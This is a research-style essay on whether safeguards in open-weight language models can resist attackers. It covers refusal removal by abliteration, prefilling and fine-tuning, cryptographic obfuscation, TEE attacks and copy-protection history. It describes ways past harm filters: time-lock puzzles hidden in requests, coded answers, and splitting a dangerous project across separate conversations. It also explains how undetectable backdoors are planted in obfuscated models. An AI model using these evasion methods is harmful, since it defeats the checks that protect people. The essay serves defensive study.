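The first two positions are compatible. Fine-tuning with enough data can teach a model things it never knew, so it would eventually defeat the safeguards of even a model with no harmful knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues don't deny this. They want safeguards to withstand more and stronger attacks, and they point out that the law generally expects developers to take reasonable care, not to stop every attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter, and raises the possibility that training a finished model can never thoroughly remove some kinds of knowledge.

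Kuo and colleagues are more pessimistic about refusals than Struppek and colleagues, who urge developers to strengthen models' internal safeguards against prefilling. Kuo and colleagues' results support some pessimism. Combining TAR with their abliteration-resistant training gave the best protection against fine-tuning of any defence they compared, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and abliteration on 67%. The defences they tested fall well short, but it doesn't follow that every defence that leaves the knowledge in place must fail. The encrypted program is a counterexample. To build a comparable defence for a public model, however, a developer would have to let everyone use the knowledge for harmless purposes without giving attackers a way to switch it on.

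## Could a released model be obfuscated so that its refusals cannot be cut out?

Prefilling, embedding-space attacks and activation attacks require access to the steps inside a running model. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can usefully read its inner workings. If a developer could obfuscate a whole chatbot, refusals included, someone who downloaded it could do little more than type in requests. Cryptographers know how to obfuscate any program in a weaker sense, under certain assumptions, but their methods are far too slow for a language model and may not hide what the developer needs to hide.

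### Revealing nothing but the answers

The strongest standard is virtual black-box obfuscation. Someone who holds the obfuscated program should learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by sending inputs to a server and reading the outputs. Write $O(P)$ for the obfuscated version of a program $P$. For every efficient attacker $A$ who has $O(P)$, there must be an efficient simulator $S$ that can only query $P$ and does almost equally well:

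$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P} = 1]\big| \le \text{negligible}$$

The output 1 stands for any yes-or-no conclusion about the program. For a language model, this standard would put someone who downloaded the model in much the same position as a customer of a closed-weight model.

In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method can meet this standard for every program (Ajorian, Lavoie and Tschudin, 2024, *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation*). The core idea is that someone who has a program's code can feed that code to the program itself (Vitalik Buterin, 2026, *Obfuscation*).

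In a simplified version, a program contains two random 256-bit numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a secret. It has two modes. In mode 0, it takes a number and returns $\beta$ if that number is $\alpha$, and zero otherwise. In mode 1, it takes another program, runs it in mode 0 on $\alpha$, and prints the secret if the result is $\beta$.

Anyone with an obfuscated copy can pass the copy to itself in mode 1. Obfuscation has to preserve behaviour, so the copy returns $\beta$ and the secret appears. Someone who can only send queries would have to guess $\alpha$ or $\beta$, with a chance of about $2^{-256}$ per try. However cleverly the obfuscation works, having the code reveals something that queries don't. (The full proof takes more work for fixed-size circuits, which can't accept inputs larger than themselves.)

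This rules out a universal method, but other programs may still be possible to obfuscate, because Barak and colleagues designed theirs to reveal its own secret. Ajorian and colleagues note that cryptographers can fully hide some simple functions, such as a password check, which gives a special output for a single input. Nobody has shown whether a language model can be obfuscated this well. A model can partly predict what code does, but it can't take many gigabytes of its own obfuscated code as input. More worryingly, Goldwasser and colleagues show that many natural functions become impossible to obfuscate to this standard if the attacker already has related information. People attacking a new model would often have an earlier version of it.

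### Putting the whole chatbot in one program

Suppose a developer did have virtual black-box obfuscation for a language model. They would need to obfuscate one program $G$ that contains the model $M$, a harm check $c$, a hidden key $k$ and the whole sampling loop:

$$y = \text{Sample}\big(M, x;\, F_k(x)\big), \qquad G(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } c(x,y) = 0 \\ \text{refusal} & \text{if } c(x,y) = 1 \end{cases}$$

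Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the model's full answer, and $F_k(x)$ is a string of random-looking numbers that the program calculates from the request and the key. The program can't accept random numbers from the attacker's machine because sampling uses them to pick tokens. An attacker who supplied the numbers could choose the opening of the answer, which would have the same effect as prefilling.

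The loop that generates the answer has to be inside the obfuscated program for a similar reason. If the developer obfuscated only the calculation of the next token, ordinary software would pass the partial answer back in at each step, and an attacker could replace it with their own text. The program also has to withhold the answer until the check has finished, or the attacker could read a harmful answer as it appeared.

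Conversations are another weak point because the program can't store earlier turns. The user's software has to resend them each time, so an attacker could forge one in which the model had already agreed to help. The developer could have the program attach to each answer a code calculated from the hidden key, and reject any earlier answer that lacks a valid code.

| Attack | Blocked? | Why |
|---|---|---|
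| Activation edits and abliteration | Yes | The attacker can't read the activations or find a refusal direction |
| Embedding-space attack | Yes | The program accepts only text and reveals no gradients |
| Prefilling | Yes | No input lets the attacker write the answer |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | The attacker has no usable weights to train |
| Text jailbreaks | No | They arrive as ordinary requests |
| Repeated queries | No | The program can't limit how often someone runs it |

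The last two rows are serious gaps. Most of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues used to beat 12 published defences needed only text. An obfuscated program would give the same answer to the same request, but changing a comma in the request would produce new random numbers and perhaps a different answer. An attacker could keep making such changes until a jailbreak worked. Buterin points out that an obfuscated program can't stop people copying it, so it can't do anything that requires keeping a record. So it can't count a user's attempts or ban anyone.

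Obfuscation would also stop honest users from fine-tuning the model for their own work and researchers from studying its activations. They could still run it privately on their own hardware, but most of the other reasons for releasing weights would be gone.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general, cryptographers turned to a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define it for pairs of circuits, $C_0$ and $C_1$, that have the same size and give the same output for every input. An efficient attacker who receives an obfuscated version of one must be unable to tell which it was:

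$$iO(C_0) \approx_c iO(C_1)$$

For example, one circuit might calculate $(a+b)^2$ and the other $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$. After obfuscation, nobody could tell which formula the programmer used.

This standard doesn't mention secrets, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any efficient iO method is also a "best possible" obfuscation, meaning its output leaks no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. To see why, suppose $Q$ is the least revealing program with the same size and behaviour as $P$. An attacker can't tell $iO(P)$ from $iO(Q)$, and anyone who had $Q$ could make $iO(Q)$ themselves. So whatever an attacker learns from $iO(P)$, they could also have learned from $Q$.

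The guarantee covers only what $Q$ hides. If an attacker can recover the unguarded model from every program with the chatbot's behaviour, they may also be able to recover it from the best possible obfuscation.

### Would the unguarded model stay hidden?

In the simplest case, a program contains a dangerous formula in a branch that no input can reach. Replacing the formula with zeros doesn't change the program's behaviour. The obfuscated versions of the two programs are therefore indistinguishable, and since one of them never contained the formula, nobody can extract it from the other.

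The same argument could protect a chatbot's refused answers, which $G$ calculates but never prints. It requires that a second program, $G'$, exist that behaves exactly like $G$ but from which nobody can extract those answers. The developer doesn't have to find $G'$, but does have to pad $G$ to the same size before obfuscating it. An attacker who could extract a refused answer from $iO(G)$ but not from $iO(G')$ could tell the two apart, which iO rules out.

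Whether $G'$ exists probably depends on the knowledge in question. For an isolated fact about a virus, $G'$ might be a model that never learned the fact, though it would have to match $G$ token for token on every possible input. A skill such as finding flaws in software is harder to separate out, because any program that gives the same good answers to ordinary programmers may need that skill in a form that an attacker can redirect. Filtering training data has much the same problem.

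Jailbreaks also count against the argument. iO's guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, so for it to apply, $G'$ must give the same harmful answer whenever some odd wording gets one out of $G$.

### Building it from standard assumptions

Until 2020, every known iO construction relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts had broken several of them. Jain and colleagues instead used four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied in other contexts.

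| Assumption | What an efficient attacker supposedly cannot do |
|---|---|
| SXDH | Given $g^x$ and $g^y$, tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element, in either of two groups that have a pairing (a special kind of multiplication) between them |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell linear equations with a small error in each from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Tell linear equations with large but rare errors from random numbers |
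| Local pseudorandom generator | Tell the generator's output from random digits, although each digit depends on only a few digits of the seed |

Earlier work had reduced the problem to one missing part, a generator that never multiplies more than two secret numbers together. Jain and colleagues built one by publishing the seed of an ordinary local generator, masked with LPN noise. LPN errors are rare and spoil only a few outputs, which a short secret correction can repair.

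The proof needs all four problems to be subexponentially hard. Roughly, this means that, for some fixed $c > 0$, even an attacker with time $2^{\lambda^c}$ cannot solve a problem of size $\lambda$.

### What happened to the assumptions in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables can all hold, takes time exponential in $n$ to solve. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) proves that a faster method exists. The result matters most for the local generator, because recovering its seed is a closely related problem.

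But the result doesn't contradict the assumptions iO relies on. For instance, an algorithm that takes $2^{n/\log n}$ steps would refute the hypothesis but still be slower than $2^{n^c}$ for every $c$ below 1. The result also has no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

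LWE also withstood a test in November, when an internal Claude model found a fast quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. The version of LWE that Jain and colleagues use has no such structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems and had strengthened the theory behind them. In August, Daniel Simon claimed to have a quantum algorithm that would threaten lattice cryptography more broadly, but his claim conflicts with a theorem by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), they had not withdrawn their theorem after Simon revised his paper in October.

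SXDH is in more doubt. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency told operators to check their systems for several kinds of cryptography, including pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that elliptic curves of about 256 bits, the size most pairing-based systems use, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

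If the attack only makes 256-bit groups too small to be secure, iO could use larger groups and run even more slowly. If the attack is efficient at every size, SXDH is false and the security proof fails. Outsiders can't tell which is the case until someone publishes the details.

A large quantum computer would break SXDH. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main pressing question in the field is whether iO that resists quantum computers exists. All current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

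### Running costs

In *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found no method that was both secure and usable. They complained that theorists required only that the overhead be polynomial, which allows a program to become enormous. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) estimates that programs obfuscated with the most conservative methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

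*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) takes much less computation than earlier methods because it removes one of the most demanding stages, but it relies on evasive LWE, a newer and less established lattice assumption. Buterin describes its running time as "planetary" instead of "galactic", which is still infeasible. The 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, an Ethereum research project to make iO practical, lists the work as 10% complete. One of its goals for the year was to demonstrate obfuscation for a program with 64 bits of input, or at least to estimate the hardware required. At about 17 bits per token, 64 bits is less than four tokens of a request.

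A language model is also a very large program. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 8 billion multiplications per token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 1,000 logic gates. Each token therefore needs around $10^{13}$ gates before obfuscation adds any overhead.

A third approach, local mixing, does not rely on proofs from standard assumptions. It adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same job. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this "a wild and risky bet", given how many earlier attempts to hide cryptographic keys in software have failed. Supporters hope that many rounds of attack and repair will eventually make it trustworthy, as happened with ordinary ciphers.

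### Hidden backdoors and hidden safeguards

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest existing theory for neural networks. It shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for circuits, it also exists for neural networks, because one can convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back. It also proves that whoever obfuscates a network can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret key can trigger. Nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, even with all the weights, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

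A standard argument shows how iO can hide a branch in a network. The branch runs only if part of the input, used as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, produces a stored string $r$. If $r$ is a long random string, almost certainly no seed produces it, so the branch never runs and the obfuscated network is indistinguishable from one without the branch. If $r$ is instead a string that the generator produces from a secret seed, the branch runs on inputs containing that seed. An attacker can't tell this string from a random one, so they can't tell that the branch can now run.

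For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a way to hide the trigger inside normal-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

This result is encouraging for safeguards because it shows that full access to a network's weights doesn't always reveal what the network can do. But a backdoor is much easier to hide than a refusal. It runs only on inputs that the key holder can make, so nobody else sees it working. A refusal has to run whenever anyone makes a harmful request, and an attacker can compare thousands of refused and accepted requests to find the boundary between them. The proof also covers only detection, so someone might still disable a hidden behaviour without finding it, for example by disturbing the inputs that trigger it.

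Obfuscation would also help dishonest developers. Users couldn't check an obfuscated model for backdoors, so they would have to trust whoever released it.

### The harm check could still be wrong

Even perfect obfuscation would protect the harm check only from tampering. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how well such checks can work when they are separate from the model. It shows that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful requests that cannot be distinguished from innocent ones by any filter that reads the request and runs significantly faster than the model.

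The proof hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of work to open. In the classic version, the solution is

$$s = a^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to square a number $t$ times in a row. The attacker conceals the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking request. The model has time to solve it and follow the instruction, while the filter doesn't.

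Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, since it solves such puzzles and obeys the instructions it finds. A developer could also avoid this limit in the obfuscated design by giving the check as much computing time as the model and letting it read the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues' classifier already reads activations, and obfuscation would stop users from deleting it.

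Another of their theorems covers filters that read the answer, and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem requires a model whose harmful answers look exactly like safe ones, and an honest developer has no reason to build one. But users can try to get a similar effect from an ordinary model by asking it to write in a code that the check doesn't recognise. They can also split a dangerous project into ten unrelated-looking chemistry questions and ask each in a separate conversation. The program keeps no record between runs, so it cannot connect them.

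## What do copy protection and secure hardware show about guarding software on a hostile machine?

Provably secure obfuscation is far too slow for a language model, but film studios and game publishers have used weaker protections on their customers' machines since the 1990s. Attackers usually broke these within days or months, and one break often let everyone else bypass the protection. Sealed hardware is harder to attack, but researchers have defeated it with equipment costing under $1,000. Users also can't freely study or change a model that runs only inside it.

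### Films, games and hidden keys

A DVD player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the key must be in the customer's home. The Content Scramble System (CSS), introduced around 1996, gave each licensed player secret keys. In October 1999 the Norwegian programmer Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous partners released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. A month later Frank Stevenson published weaknesses in the cipher, which used only 40-bit keys. One weakness let an ordinary desktop computer recover a disc's key in under 18 seconds. The designers had planned to leave leaked player keys off new discs, but Stevenson's methods let anyone work out all the valid ones.

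The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs from 2006, had a strong cipher with 128-bit keys. Hackers left the cipher alone. They ran player programs under a debugger, a tool for inspecting software while it runs, and read the keys from memory. The system's owners could issue new keys for new discs, with mixed results:

| Key version | First discs | Circumvented | Time to failure |
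|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Same day |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

Denuvo, which has protected PC games since 2014, obfuscates parts of a game's code and ties each copy to the customer's machine. Crackers took about six months to break the protection on *Rise of the Tomb Raider* in 2016, but only five days for *Resident Evil 7* in January 2017.

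White-box cryptography is meant to stop people from reading keys out of memory. Designers merge the key into large lookup tables, so the program can encrypt or decrypt without holding the key in readable form. Cryptographers published the first such version of AES, the standard cipher, in 2002, and others showed how to extract its key in 2004. In the public WhibOx contests, designers have submitted programs with hidden keys for anyone to attack. Attackers broke all 94 entries in 2017, and the strongest lasted 28 days. Three entries survived the 2019 contest, but researchers published a way to break them the next year.

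A designer of white-box cryptography has to hide only a short key in a program that does one simple task, which looks easier than hiding the mechanism that makes a model refuse.

### Break once, run everywhere

Security engineers say "break once, run everywhere" of a protection that fails for everyone once one skilled person breaks it. Few people who watch DVDs on a computer know how CSS works, and they don't need to, because their player software can use libdvdcss, a free decryption library. Its developers released a new version in July 2026, nearly 27 years after DeCSS. When someone published an AACS key in 2007, the system's owners sent takedown notices to websites, but users kept posting the key, and sites such as Digg eventually allowed it.

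If breaking a safeguard costs $C$ and $N$ people use the result, the average cost is $C/N$ each. A safeguard that takes $100,000 of expert work to remove therefore costs 10,000 users an average of $10 each, though most of them pay nothing in practice.

People already share abliterated models in this way, such as the version of Gemma 3 that Struppek and colleagues used. An attacker doesn't need to share a whole model, though. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, a refusal direction takes up about 8 kilobytes and a universal embedding-space attack with 20 vectors about 160 kilobytes.

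Sharing a successful attack helps other attackers less if each harmful request needs its own attack, as Kuo and colleagues found to some extent with TAR. Developers could usefully report how well a successful attack transfers to new requests, because the first attacker's effort is a poor guide to how much effort later attackers will need.

### What a delay is worth

Copy protection can be worth its cost even if it eventually fails. A game earns much of its revenue soon after release, so a publisher may be satisfied with protection that lasts two months. New AACS keys could also protect new films for a while. In April 2007 the AACS consortium revoked the keys of two player programs, so users of those programs had to install an update to watch new discs. Anyone with the old keys could still decrypt discs already on sale.

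Released weights are like those older discs. A developer can improve the next model, but copies of the released one will stay on other people's machines for years, and attackers can try each new method on them.

The value of a delay therefore depends on whether the danger passes. If a safeguard kept people from using a model to find software flaws for three months, software companies could find and fix many of the same flaws in that time. But instructions for making a toxin would be just as dangerous three months later.

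### AI and reverse engineering

Most practical obfuscation relies on attackers giving up because a disguised program takes so long to work out. AI has made related work much faster. On 15 October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of video games from the finished programs, announced that the site was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It*, reports that a moderately sized game used to take a group of contributors years. The administrator wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, with guidance and review from people, had greatly sped up the work and broken the community side of it.

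AI agents do well at decompilation because they can check their own results. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) describes how an agent writes source code, compiles it with the original compiler and compares the result with the original game byte by byte. It can repeat this for hours without a person grading its attempts. One developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable *Call of Duty* game from 2009. But many of the projects in the news built on five or six years of volunteers' work, and AI mostly completed what was left.

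Ordinary compiling discards names and comments but isn't designed to mislead the reader, so these results don't show that AI can undo deliberate obfuscation as quickly. But an attacker can automatically check whether a simplified version of an obfuscated program behaves like the original.

Developers continue to build stronger disguises for neural networks. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, replace simple arithmetic with equivalent expressions that are harder to read. For whole numbers, for instance,

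$$x - y = (x \oplus y) - 2\,(\lnot x \land y)$$

where $\oplus$, $\lnot$ and $\land$ are logical operations on the binary digits. If $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 3, the right-hand side is $6 - 2 \times 2 = 2$. Their method extends this trick to the fractional numbers that neural networks use. On average, an existing analysis tool correctly identified only 4.51% of the operations in the protected networks, about 33 percentage points less than with earlier protection. Hu and colleagues describe the aim of obfuscation as making reverse engineering more expensive, and accept that advanced tools can simplify such expressions in principle.

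Someone trying to remove a refusal can't check their work as reliably as someone rebuilding a game. An attacker can test automatically whether the model complied, but has no correct answer to compare its reply with. Hacking is an exception, because the attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works.

### Weights that need permission

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to distribute models so that people can run them on their own machines but use them only with the owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. For each request $x$, the user sends the owner a value $h(x)$ calculated from it, and the owner returns a token $p$ that works only for that request. The model should answer well with a valid token and badly without one.

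A simple version would put a check in front of the original model $M$:

$$M_{\text{oml}}(x,p) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is valid for } h(x) \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Anyone with the weights could delete the check and run $M$ directly. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would be as hard as retraining the model.

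They prove three results about whether this is possible. No scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted requests, because the answers alone are enough to reconstruct what the model does. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the models in question, a computationally secure scheme exists too. The third result limits how many answers the owner can safely permit. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, an attacker can train a copy with average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

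$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

permitted answers, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class of models and $C$ is a constant. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of answers needed. The limit may be very large for a language model, but many users could pool their answers.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would keep the weights hidden while the model runs, and only the owner could decrypt the answers. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. A token that normally takes a fiftieth of a second would take between 20 seconds and 33 minutes.

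OML 1.0, the version actually built, only detects violations after they happen. It trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, called fingerprints. Inspectors then put these questions to public services that run the model and check whether each service reported the use. If a service fails to report a share $\alpha$ of its queries, inspectors using $n$ independent fingerprints catch it with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. If a tenth of queries go unreported, 50 fingerprints give a probability of about 99.5%. This could deter a company that sells access to the model, but inspectors can't query a model on somebody's home computer.

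OML's tokens would also be an awkward way to enforce refusals. The owner has to see a request to judge it, so users would lose much of the privacy of running a model locally. If $h(x)$ hides the request, the owner can charge for an answer but can't tell whether the answer would be harmful.

Some schemes hide the weights without involving the owner in each request. TaylorMLP publishes a list of coefficients in place of certain weights. The model still works but runs up to eight times slower, to discourage abuse. Each coefficient is an original weight multiplied by another number, plus a constant in some cases. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six models. The most expensive attack took under ten minutes and cost 22 cents. TaylorMLP's security had rested on informal arguments,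 so the paper also proposes formal definitions for testing future schemes.

### Keeping part of the model in a sealed chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that keeps programs and data secret even from someone who controls the rest of the computer's software. It can also produce a signed report of what it is running, called an attestation. A developer could send encrypted weights to a customer and release the key only after checking this report. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a notice about an attack on TEEs, lists training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats among the uses of TEEs.

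Many TEEs have little memory, so some schemes keep only a small part of a model inside one. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) altered 275 of the more than 11 million weights in an image classifier and kept the original values in a TEE. Without those values, the classifier's accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing at random among ten categories.

However, the altered weights may be easy to find. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a trained network's weights form a smooth curve when sorted, while the altered ones stand out as clusters. An attacker can then retrain just those weights. Zheng and colleagues instead break up all the filters in each protected layer, mix in decoys and shuffle the pieces. An ordinary graphics processor does most of the calculation, and the TEE reassembles the results. Zheng and colleagues designed the method for image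 models and assume the TEE is perfectly secure. Zhou and colleagues also leave attacks on the TEE out of their analysis.

Both schemes protect against thieves, because copied weights are useless without the sealed chip. But the chip's owner gets a fully working model, so a person who wants harmful answers could buy the device. NNSplitter also does most of the calculation in ordinary memory, where that person could read and change many of the activations.

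### TEE.fail

The assumption that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is perfectly secure looks doubtful when the attacker owns the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current server processors that a hobbyist could carry out with second-hand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The processor encrypts data it writes to memory, but current server versions use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. The researchers put a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic, and changed the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the device. They then recorded the encrypted form of each entry in a table the processor uses for signing, and matched later reads to these entries to work out the secret signing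 key piece by piece.

On a fully updated Intel machine, the attack gave the researchers a key that let them forge attestations for hardware with no protection. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing while running the work outside any TEE. On AMD's newest version, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) covered the attack in October, weeks after the disclosure of Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks on an older type of memory.

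If a developer releases a decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation, someone who forges an attestation could get the key and publish the decrypted weights. Chuang and colleagues don't report extracting a language model's weights, however.

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they expect data centres to control who can touch the machines. An attacker with the machine at home faces no such control. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Some services that rely on TEEs have therefore begun checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre. A developer could do the same, but customers could then run the model only in approved places.

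### Controlling access and controlling use

Copy protection only has to control who may use something. A customer who has paid for a film may watch all of it, for any reason. Anyone may use an open-weight model, so its safeguard has to control which requests the model answers. A key or a sealed chip can confirm that a user has permission, but it can't determine whether someone asking about poisons is studying toxicology or planning to poison someone.

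Safeguards have one advantage over copy protection. Someone with a pirated film can see at once whether it works, but wrong instructions for a weapon can look just like correct ones.

To enforce refusals with sealed hardware, a developer would have to put the whole model, token sampling and the conversation history inside it, much as with an obfuscated chatbot. Sealed hardware could also count a user's attempts, which an obfuscated program can't. But Chuang and colleagues note that server TEEs no longer protect against replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents, so someone with physical access might be able to reset the count.

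Customers could still run such a model on their own premises and keep their data private. They would need the developer's permission to fine-tune it or examine its activations, and the developer could refuse to issue keys for new machines. These limits would make it more like a closed-weight model than one that people can download and use as they like.
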